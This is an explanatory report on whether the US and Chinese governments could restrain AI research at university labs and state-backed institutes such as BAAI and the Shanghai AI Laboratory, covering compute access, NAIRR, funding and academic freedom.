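# University labs and state-backed AI research institutes in the US and China: who can restrain their research

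## The two kinds of laboratory and what restraining research means

Companies train the best-known AI models, but other organisations also do AI research. In the United States, professors and their students do a great deal of it at universities, mostly with public money and relatively few computers. China has university groups too, along with institutes that government bodies founded and still support, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of these institutes train their own large models.

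These laboratories matter to anyone who hopes that governments could slow AI development. If Washington and Beijing each promised to hold back some dangerous line of research, each promise would be only as reliable as the government's control over everyone able to do the work, including people outside companies. It is not obvious that a Chinese institute on the state payroll would stop when the state told it to, or that an American university that depends on federal grants would stop when Washington told it to, though officials in the other country might assume so.

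### Who runs the research

A typical American group consists of a professor, a few doctoral students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher. The professor picks the topics and applies for grants, each of which funds a particular project for a few years. The students run their experiments on a cluster, a set of linked computers that they share with the rest of the department or university. Nobody above the professor assigns the research question, and the students need published papers to build careers.

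The group's machines are modest. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) for days at a time. Better-off respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, so they depended on whatever their institution owned, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for a turn. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four desktop-grade GPUs in a single machine. The sample was small and recruited by word of mouth and on social media, so these figures are rough and don't represent an American average.

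A Chinese state-backed institute looks more like the research division of a company. It has a director, salaried researchers and engineers, a government sponsor, and often enough chips to train its own models. The *Profile* of the Shanghai AI Laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, lists Zhou Bowen as the laboratory's head since July 2024. He was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and director of AI research at the online retailer JD.com. MERICS classes the laboratory as one of China's new-type R&D institutions, which have government backing and looser rules on hiring and spending than older state institutes. It also says that big technology firms drive AI in the United States, while state-backed laboratories are among the frontrunners in China. That judgement dates from around the end of 2024, but older data support it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*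 (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese research organisations had produced a notable share of the large models trained outside industry, and described the money and computing power that laboratories such as BAAI provide as unrivalled.

A government that wants to stop a project at a state-backed institute can call the director, who can cancel it and move the staff to another project the next day. No one at an American university has quite that authority. A university president can shut down a computer cluster but does not normally choose what a professor works on.

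Ordinary Chinese university groups are a third case, closer to the American one because they too consist of a professor, students, grants and shared machines. Freie Universität Berlin's *Academic Freedom Is under Pressure in China* describes research in the country as heavily dependent on local or national government money, so these groups, like the institutes, rely on state funding. But they have no single chain of command, so whatever control Beijing has over one institute director does not automatically extend to the many professors who run these groups.

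### Compute, open weights and algorithmic progress

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Researchers count it either in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Knowing a chip's speed makes it easy to convert between the two. Khandelwal and colleagues list the A100, a GPU built for data centres, at $19,000 and about 310 trillion operations per second. The RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, cost $1,300 and performs about 70 trillion.

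A standard rule of thumb gives the compute that a language model needs for training:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some models use only part of them for any given piece of text, and the ones in use are called active parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text on which the model trains, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, but it is good enough for comparing sizes.

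Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Four A100s at full speed perform about 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a typical university group could in principle manage it. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same four chips about 150 years.

Even these figures overstate what the small group can do, since chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives. Khandelwal and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with timed training runs and found that untuned code took six times as long as calculated. Tuning the code recovered much of the lost time. Pythia-1B, an openly published model with 1 billion parameters, would have taken 41 days to train on four A100s with off-the-shelf settings and took 18 with the best settings they found.

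University groups can work on models far larger than any they could train because some developers publish open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. Google's release of the language model BERT in 2018 is an early example. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. A government may be able to prevent a laboratory from training a large model, but it can do very little about a model the laboratory has already downloaded.

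Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability for less compute. The speedup in the Pythia run was related but different, because the tuning kept the chips busier, whereas algorithmic progress cuts the number of operations a capability requires. Either way, a limit stated in chips or FLOP loosens over time. If new methods let developers reach a capability with a third of the compute, a cap that used to rule it out may no longer do so. New methods can also come from people who have never trained a large model.

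### What counts as restraint

In this report, a government or laboratory restrains a line of AI research when it stops, limits or delays the work, or keeps it unpublished, because of its risks. If a government cancels grants to save money or to punish a university, that does not count as restraint, though it may well reduce AI research and can show how much control the government has over it.

The word covers several different acts, and different people have to perform them.

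| Act | Who has to act | What the laboratory can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to fund | A grant agency, ministry or city sponsor | Find other money, or do work that costs little |
| Refusing computing time | Whoever runs the cluster or the shared national machines | Use small models, work on theory, rent chips elsewhere |
| Forbidding a project | A body with legal or managerial authority over the researchers | Take up a neighbouring question that the order does not cover |
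| Capping a training run | A regulator or cluster operator able to measure the run | Train below the cap and look for cheaper methods |
| Blocking publication | An employer, a censor or an export-control office | Finish the research and use the results privately |
| Halting voluntarily | The researchers themselves | Start again whenever they choose |

Control over one of these does not give control over the others. If an agency turns down a proposal, the professor may still do the project with a donor's money. The managers of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers computing time, can refuse an applicant, but they have no say over the applicant's own machines. A censor can block a paper, but the laboratory can still run the model. A cap on training runs does not stop a laboratory from publishing a cheaper way to train, and nobody can recall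 the paper once it is out.

The acts also require a government to know different things. To refuse money, an official only needs to read the application. To enforce a cap, someone has to know that a training run is happening and how large it is. That is feasible for a hall of several thousand chips but nearly impossible for four GPUs under a desk. The four GPUs matter much less for training, though they may matter as much as anything else for new ideas.

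The table leaves out appointments because they work through the other acts. A government that chooses a laboratory's director can hope that the director will forbid the project or withhold the machines without being formally ordered to. The Academic Freedom Index (2026) report lists leadership appointments, conditional funding, and restrictions on hiring and research content as ways governments can indirectly control universities that have weak autonomy.

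### Academic freedom and its measurement

Academic freedom is scholars' freedom to choose research questions, publish results and criticise authorities without reprisal. Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index* (2026) gives the index's longer definition, which follows a 1997 UNESCO recommendation and includes freedom from institutional censorship.

The acts in the table conflict with this freedom to very different degrees. A ban on publishing or an order to drop a topic violates it directly. A refusal to fund research is harder to object to, because UNESCO's text describes university autonomy as compatible with public accountability, particularly for state funding, and academic freedom has never included a right to large numbers of GPUs. So a country could protect its scholars well and still keep considerable power over expensive research. The protection would most limit its power over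 cheap research and the publication of methods, which governments already find difficult to see.

The index comes from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which collects data on democracy. Country experts, 2,357 of them for the latest edition, rate five things on scales from 0 to 4:

- freedom to research and teach
- freedom of academic exchange and dissemination
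- the institutional autonomy of universities
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security intrusions
- freedom of academic and cultural expression

The raw ratings are not directly comparable, since one expert's 3 may be another's 2. The Academic Freedom Index team therefore has some experts rate several countries and asks all of them to rate the same invented cases. A statistical model uses these overlaps to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, then combines the five indicators into one score from 0 to 1 with a range of uncertainty. Each new edition also recalculates past scores, because experts revise old ratings and new experts join, so scores from different editions are not exactly comparable.

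The American academic freedom score for 2025 is 0.40, according to Delta's *Index shows global decline in academic freedom; Netherlands no longer a frontrunner*. The previous year's edition of the index gave the United States 0.91 to 0.92 from 2014 to 2019 and 0.68 in 2024, according to T-invariant's *Academic Freedom is Eroding Even in Democracies* (2025). Delta reports a 50% fall over the decade, while the newsletter writer Amanda, in *Uh ... what's going on with academic freedom?*, reports 57%, which fits the scores better. Delta may have carried over the 50% fall that the index's own report gives for institutional autonomy alone.

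Autonomy is the indicator most relevant to a government's control of laboratories. In the United States it was 3.3 in 2019, on the scale from 0 to 4. FAU's *The Autonomy of Universities in the USA Falls Far Behind Peer Group* (2026) records a drop from 2.4 to 1.7 between 2024 and 2025 and attributes it mostly to coercive federal action. This shows that the US government can put heavy pressure on universities, but not that it could direct that pressure at one risky line of AI research and sustain it.

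China ranks far lower than the United States in the 2026 edition of the index. By central estimate, it is tenth from the bottom of 179 countries and territories, while the United States is about 117th. An earlier edition gave China a score of 0.082, according to Chinascope's *Think Tank’s New Academic Freedom Index*. China's score was never high, and by 2024 it had declined significantly further.

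The index is weak evidence that Beijing can stop whatever research it likes. Its experts rate higher education as a whole, including history and law departments, and institutes such as BAAI are not universities. The pressure also varies by subject. Drinhausen (2025), in *Academic Freedom*, observes that researchers in fields where the Chinese state wants scientific progress often have more freedom than their colleagues abroad, along with public money and large datasets. She names AI as one of the technologies the state supports. Historians who write about forbidden subjects already know what the authorities want, but the authorities have mostly told AI laboratories to go faster, so China's score gives little idea of how a laboratory would respond to an order to stop.

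## Computing power and public money in US universities

Universities used to train most of the largest AI models. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models from around the world, counting a model as notable if it was heavily cited, mattered historically or advanced the state of the art. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, the share trained by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without academic partners trained around 81% of the models in this group.

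The gap was especially wide for language models and other models trained on huge amounts of unlabelled data. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academics alone made one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. The team used supercomputers at the federal Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest company model.

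Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a list maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found no notable models from academia for 2024.

The old 10% is a share of only the models trained with the most compute, while the new 1% is a share of all notable models, including those trained with little compute. Universities should do better on the second measure, so the real decline is probably steeper than a drop from 10% to 1%. However, Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and a group that publishes a good training method without an impressive model may never appear on the list. The count is therefore a much weaker measure of who develops new ideas than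 of who trains notable models.

### What university groups have to work with

The typical figure of four GPUs that Khandelwal and colleagues found for 2024 is the number available to one person or project, not to a whole department. About 60% of their respondents were doctoral students, and a student may get only four GPUs even at a university with several hundred.

Some 41% of respondents said that their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits a training run to the GPUs in a single machine, usually eight at most. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation of data-centre GPU. Most used their chips to adapt or run existing models or to train small ones. Of all respondents, 17% trained language models or similar systems from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster three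 out of five or lower.

Few respondents had money to rent cloud computers, and renting would not have helped much. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100 chips at under $200,000, and the cost of reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. A group that expects to keep its chips in steady use is better off buying them, if it can pay the full price up front.

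The survey is more than two years old, but newer evidence is similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025, and uses a language model to extract the GPUs that each paper reported. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware had a rated speed of 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly the rated speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more.

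These papers come from all over the world, and some have authors at companies, who tend to report more powerful hardware, so the median for American universities alone could be lower. The estimate could also be off in either direction because only 38.5% of the papers named both the type and the number of their GPUs. Still, a small survey of individuals and a large collection of papers both give a figure of about four chips, which makes the survey's result more believable than it would be from 50 respondents alone.

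### A frontier training run on four chips

Suppose a group is better equipped than most in the survey and has four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nvidia rates the fastest version at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format common in training. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, a study from a Georgetown University think tank, converts federal supercomputers into H100s at a rate that implies about 7.5 × 10¹⁴, which fits a slower version. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed. For well-tuned code, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU is reasonable, which is 40% to 53% of the rated speed, depending on the version.

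Four such chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 2,000 years

CSET's estimates of training times imply that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A developer with better methods might need less than 10²⁶ FLOP today, but even 10²⁵ would take the four chips 200 years.

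A small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule that training takes 6 × active parameters × tokens. The same four chips would finish in about 21 hours. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four H100s could train Pythia-1B in eight days. Pythia-1B is trained on about 300 billion tokens, 15 times as many as in this example, so at that rate the example would take about 13 hours. The speed assumed in the 21-hour estimate is therefore, if anything, a little low.

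The table extends the calculation to larger collections of chips. One row uses Vista, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), written by a director at the center, says Vista has 608 H100-class chips.

| Chips | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 H100s | 21 hours | 20 months | 2,000 years |
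| 608 (all of Vista) | 8 minutes | 4 days | 13 years |
| 29,000 | 10 seconds | 2 hours | 100 days |

The times assume that every chip keeps up the same useful speed, which gets harder as the number of chips grows. Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that an H100 cost about $30,000. At that price, the 29,000 chips in the last row would cost around $870 million, excluding the building and electricity. No university research budget could cover that. Public machines matter most for the model in the middle column, which a group with four chips could not practically train but a national facility could train easily.

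### How a researcher gets time on NAIRR

NAIRR is the main federal attempt to close this gap for AI research. A 2020 law called for a task force to study the idea, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic science at American universities, launched a pilot in January 2024. NSF leads the pilot and lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. They mostly contribute things they already have. For example, the Energy Department offered time on a supercomputer, NASA offered datasets, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

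ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, from the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, invites applications from researchers and teachers at universities, non-profits, federal laboratories and state, local or tribal agencies in the United States, and from startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Everyone on a project has to work through an organisation physically based in the country. Only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens, as Dahan notes, so foreign doctoral students can use most of them.

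The applicant writes a request of up to three pages that describes the project, names everyone on the team and calculates how much computing the project needs. Twenty training runs like the small one above, each using four chips for 21 hours, would require about 1,700 GPU-hours. Applicants can submit requests at any time, and reviewers consider them about once a month. At least two people read each request and judge whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready and able to do it, whether it needs NAIRR's resources and whether the applicant has justified the amount.

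A request that passes goes to a matching committee, which includes a representative from every organisation that supplies resources. The committee can reduce the amount or send the project to a different machine. Companies are on the committee too, but an applicant who wants only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from them. Applicants get an answer within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. The group then has 12 months to use its computing time and must make the results openly available. People who first need to test their code can apply for a start-up award of up to three months on a single resource and get a decision within two weeks.

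The award includes no money. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that applicants should already have funding for the research itself, so a professor still needs a grant or a gift to pay the students. NSF grants have become harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals funded dropped from 26% to 19%.

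### NAIRR's computing power and its users

CSET estimated NAIRR's total capacity as of April 2024 at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. However, Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer at Oak Ridge, supplied 87.5% of that capacity and was due to close in October 2024. NAIRR projects also shared the machines with other users, so they got only part of the computing time. CSET calculated that the hours projects had actually received amounted to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At perfect efficiency, that would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but far too little to train GPT-4.

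Without Summit, the remaining machines in CSET's estimate equal only about 600 H100s. NAIRR has since added newer machines. The federally supported systems on Dahan's list for January 2026 include 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres, and older GPUs add the equivalent of about 400 more at their rated speeds, for a total of roughly 1,800 H100s. This total excludes donated cloud computing and a few machines with specialised AI chips, and it counts whole machines even though NAIRR still shares them with other users.

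Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so NAIRR's federal GPUs make up about one ten-thousandth of it. If engineers could join all 1,360 H100-class chips into one machine for a single project, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly six years.

Published counts of NAIRR's users vary because they have different dates and count different things:

- More than 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months, to mid-2025, in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).
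- More than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, on the undated NSF programme page, which dates from before the operations centre opened.
- More than 800 research projects, in the NSF announcement of the operations centre in September 2026.
- About 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years, to mid-2026, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*.

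The counts of 400 and 900 both cover teams and educators, so the total more than doubled in about a year. The 900 is consistent with the 800 because it also includes people who used NAIRR only for teaching.

Nine hundred awards in two and a half years is 360 a year. If each award lasts a year and all use the federal GPUs, the average award gets the equivalent of at most five H100s. That is several times faster than the four A100s of a typical university group, but it is still the same kind of resource. Some projects get much more than the average, and many get less.

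The operations centre won't change this by itself. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will build a single website for the programme, coordinate the suppliers, train users and gradually take over the pilot's functions. NSF's call for proposals barred the centre from using the award to buy or operate the machines researchers use for their projects, or to run competitions for new machines. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years.

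### Who pays for public computing

The task force planned a much larger program, a full NAIRR that it estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ*. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, NSF said it would continue the pilot, which it called a proof of concept for a potential full version. Congress Docket, an unofficial legislation tracker, lists a Senate bill, S. 4441, that would establish NAIRR in law within NSF.

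A reported increase of $400 million in NAIRR's budget is therefore hard to believe. NAIRR sits in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which spent $249 million on about 380 award actions in the 2025 fiscal year (NSF, 2026). That total covers most of the office's work but excludes the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large new supercomputing site in Texas with a separate construction account. An extra $400 million for NAIRR would be 1.6 times the total. The reported figure may come from adding up pledges, other agencies' programmes or several years of spending.

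NSF is also poorly placed to pay for such an increase. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, compares the $8.75 billion Congress last enacted with the $4 billion President Trump requested for the 2027 fiscal year. The House subcommittee's bill of April 30 recommended $7 billion, 20% less than the enacted amount.

In August 2026 NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, almost three times the NAIRR operations centre's award. The hubs will bring together states, universities, companies and donors to give researchers more computing power nearby. The NAIRR centre is supposed to coordinate with the hubs, so users may eventually see them all as parts of one system.

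The Energy Department spends on a larger scale. It leads the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and in March 2026 it opened a $293 million call for research as part of it. Allen and Taufer point out that the first deadline came about six weeks later, which suited universities that already had teams, partners and grant-writing staff. The department also runs the big public supercomputers. The White House's 2027 budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to R&D World. University researchers can apply for time on such machines, but they belong to federal laboratories, whose main work is the department's own science.

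A few states have built their own computing facilities. New York's governor announced Empire AI, a computing centre for the state's universities, in January 2024, with $400 million in public and private money. Wealthy universities also buy their own chips. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in the same year, 75 times as many as the lucky group in the worked example has. The cluster would need about 26 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

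Middle Tennessee State University is at the other end. A team there is teaching robots from about 12,000 processed videos. The researcher in charge told Government Technology that the project needed more computing power than the campus had, so the team used the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center through NAIRR. A group like this one could not do the project without NAIRR, while a group at Princeton has more choices, even when a public programme turns it down.

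### Concentrated use and company donations

R1 universities, the US category for those with the most research activity, had about 71% of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared national resources between 2014 and 2023, Allen and Taufer report. Their analysis of university spending covers 146 R1 universities. ACCESS, the NSF programme that now allocates time on many of these machines, has served more than 2,000 institutions. These usage figures mostly predate NAIRR, which might have a wider spread of users, though its criteria also favour experienced teams with projects ready to start.

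Research money is also becoming more concentrated. In the Computing Research Association's survey of American computing departments that grant doctorates, median research spending rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, but the growth in the latest year came from the best-funded departments. The threshold for the top tenth rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the poorest quarter hardly changed. In states that historically receive little NSF money, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

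Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in hardware. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful GPUs accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported GPU capacity. The same papers received only 27% to 32% of the citations, an early sign that small experiments can be influential.

NAIRR depends heavily on companies. The pledges for which NSF lists a dollar value total about $57 million, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft, compared with $35 million for the operations centre. The companies valued their own products, so the cost to them is presumably lower. NSF says Voltage Park, a cloud company, also gave one million H100 GPU-hours, with no dollar value listed. That equals 114 chips running all year, a substantial addition to the 1,360.

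The donors also choose what to support. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI reserved up to $1 million in credits for work on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. Outside NAIRR, Google's charitable arm committed $5 million to Georgia Tech (2026) to help scientists around the country use AI. Nvidia is putting $77 million and NSF $75 million into a project led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science.

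Company resources can also disappear quickly. In January 2026 Dahan listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause". DGX Cloud had accounted for $24 million of Nvidia's $30 million pledge. The resources may have been paused because projects had claimed all that the companies offered, which ALCF warns can lead to resources leaving the programme. Federal machines are a steadier resource, but they also depend on awards that expire, and NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

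## How China's state-backed institutes are founded, paid for and supplied

NAIRR lends American researchers time on machines that other organisations own, while Chinese city governments have set up whole institutes with their own staff and research plans. The best known in AI are BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both of which are new-type R&D institutions.

These institutes exist alongside an older system that an American professor would recognise. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds research in all the sciences, put about $6 billion into basic research in 2023. That December it announced six projects on generative AI. The government also gives steady funding to State Key Laboratories, which are hosted by universities, institutes and companies. Luong counts $925 million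 for them in 2019 from two ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There were 469 known laboratories in 2022, nearly 40% of them run by companies, so that comes to roughly $2 million or $3 million each. That is enough to pay staff and buy a small computing cluster, but not to train a large model.

### What a new-type institution may do

Older state institutes account to a government department for small sums and individual posts. The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's 2026 departmental budget (*上海市2026年市级部门预算*) covers 27 bodies. One, a science library, has filled 12 of its 15 authorised posts. Another body's entry includes 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) to update an exhibition on the city's scientific archives.

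The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) set out a looser arrangement. An institution of the new type may:

- register as a company, a public institution or a private non-profit
- choose its own research topics and move people and equipment between teams
- recruit openly and pay market salaries tied to performance
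- reward staff with shares, options or part of the income from their inventions
- combine money from investors, contracts, technology sales and government grants

The ministry wanted research that industry could use, which the older institutes had struggled to produce. Market salaries matter especially in AI, where institutes compete with technology companies for engineers.

The government keeps influence over these institutes in several ways. Local governments may pay for an institute's buildings, equipment and running costs, and may tie this support to performance reviews. A supervising body or funder is supposed to make sure the institute keeps to its purpose, and whoever founded the institute may dissolve it. Each institute must also have a Communist Party organisation.

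In the ministry's model, a board selects the head, approves the budget and reviews the annual work plan. Its members should include funders, industry experts and representatives of the institution. A city that provides most of the money would therefore have a say in choosing the head, even if no official could formally appoint one. The document is guidance, and several of its rules apply only "in principle", so individual institutes may work differently.

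### BAAI's founders and staff

In March 2025, BAAI objected to American export restrictions and called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Most English-speaking readers would take this to mean that the government neither founded nor ran it.

Beijing's science commission and Haidian District launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018, according to Beijing Daily, the city's official newspaper. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, name more senior sponsors: the national science ministry, Beijing's Party committee and the city government. Both accounts can be true, since a city commission can launch an institute with backing from higher authorities.

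"Private" probably refers to BAAI's legal registration. One of the forms the ministry allows is usually translated as "private non-enterprise unit", a non-profit that is legally separate from the government and may not pay dividends to its funders. The guidance does not prevent a city from starting such a body or paying its running costs. BAAI's description may therefore be legally correct, but it is a poor guide to how much influence Beijing has.

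Beijing Daily reported that by late 2021 BAAI had more than 260 research staff, including over 160 who worked there full time and 94 part-time "BAAI scholars". According to Ding and Xiao, the institute brings together academics from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with senior people from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance.

BAAI's director cannot simply reassign the part-time scholars. BAAI can end a scholar's project there, but the scholar still has a job and students at a university. BAAI has also had trouble supervising such a large group. In April 2022 it emerged that more than ten sections of BAAI's 200-page review of large models contained plagiarism. The review had nearly 100 co-authors, and journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section.

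### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020. An institute in its category can take any of the three legal forms, and either a board or the city itself could have appointed its head, Zhou Bowen. Market salaries are meant to attract people from industry, which is where Zhou came from.

The laboratory works closely with companies and universities, and built its first large language model, InternLM, with the AI company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It also has a semi-official role in the industry that an ordinary university department would not normally have. In July 2023 the authorities chose six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to develop national standards for large language models under the laboratory's leadership, according to MERICS's *China's AI development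 model in an era of technological deglobalization*.

### Budgets that nobody publishes

Unsourced claims circulate online that these institutes receive several billion yuan a year. No official budget supports them, and neither institute's budget is public.

Shanghai's accounts help test whether such a figure is plausible. The science commission plans to spend 7.58 billion yuan in 2026, slightly over $1 billion. If the commission alone gave the laboratory 3 billion yuan a year, that would take up 40% of a budget that also pays for the city's science museums, biomedical research and much else. The laboratory is not among the 27 bodies that the budget covers.

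The laboratory could still receive a large grant from the budget, as part of either the 1.66 billion yuan for high-technology research or the 1.1 billion for special basic research projects. Another city department, a district, the central government or a state-owned company could also contribute. Together, these sources could provide several billion yuan, but nobody has shown that they do.

The evidence is better on how steady the funding is. In its review of its 2024 work, the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission promised long-term funding for new-type institutions that take on strategic tasks, and named AI among the fields it wanted to develop. Beijing has ten institutions of this type, which offer researchers long-term, stable support, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&amp;D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). An American professor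 with a three-year grant and a 12-month NAIRR award has to reapply much more often.

### Wu Dao and the early lead of the institutes

BAAI became famous for Wu Dao, a family of models it developed with university partners. In the summer of 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. English-language reports described the model as the largest language model ever trained and said it could do tasks ranging from writing to protein folding.

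Ding and Xiao found this badly exaggerated. Wu Dao 2.0 was a collection of separate models for language, images and other tasks, one of which was a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. No paper clearly described the model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not judge what it could do.

Their study covers 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, chosen for their size and training compute. They read the papers, interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and recorded who built each model. BAAI is listed as a developer of nine, and Tsinghua helped with seven of those. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, another government-backed institute, contributed to two more. Companies built only seven of the 26 without a university or institute.

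Ding and Xiao conclude that the Chinese government was much more involved than Western governments, often by paying for computing power or bringing companies and academics together. They contrast this with the older practice of giving grants through the national science foundation. BAAI's listed contributions to one Wu Dao language model include supplying the computing power.

The study's list of developers is more reliable than its compute estimates. It gives Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 a training compute of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same entry lists 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, which by the usual rule require about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly ten thousand times as much. For GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua, BAAI and the company Zhipu, it lists 96 GPUs and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. The developers' own paper describes 96 servers with eight GPUs each and 400 billion training tokens, which gives

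6 × (130 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Ding and Xiao report almost exactly the same compute for GPT-3, so in August 2022 a partnership that included BAAI could match the compute used for a leading American model from two years earlier.

GLM is also an example of work moving into companies. BAAI and Tsinghua were among the developers of the first version in 2021. Zhipu joined for GLM-130B and has continued the series since.

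### What the institutes build now

BAAI still publishes a great deal. It claims to have released about 200 open models and nearly 100 datasets, and says its models have been downloaded more than 600 million times (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Download counts tend to overstate use, because automated systems often fetch the same model many times. Many of the downloads are probably of BGE, a family of small models that convert text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare meanings.

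BAAI's larger recent projects include RoboBrain, a series of models for controlling robots, and Emu3.5, a model released in October 2025 that handles text, images and video. It also leads development of FlagOS, open software that helps AI programs run on chips from different manufacturers. This is useful to Chinese laboratories, which often have to work with whatever chips they can get.

Emu3.5 gives some idea of BAAI's computing power. According to its technical report, the model has about 34 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from video. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took at least 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would occupy 1,000 H100s for two months. NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips would need about six weeks if no one else used them. So BAAI can devote far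 more compute to one project than an American university group can expect from NAIRR.

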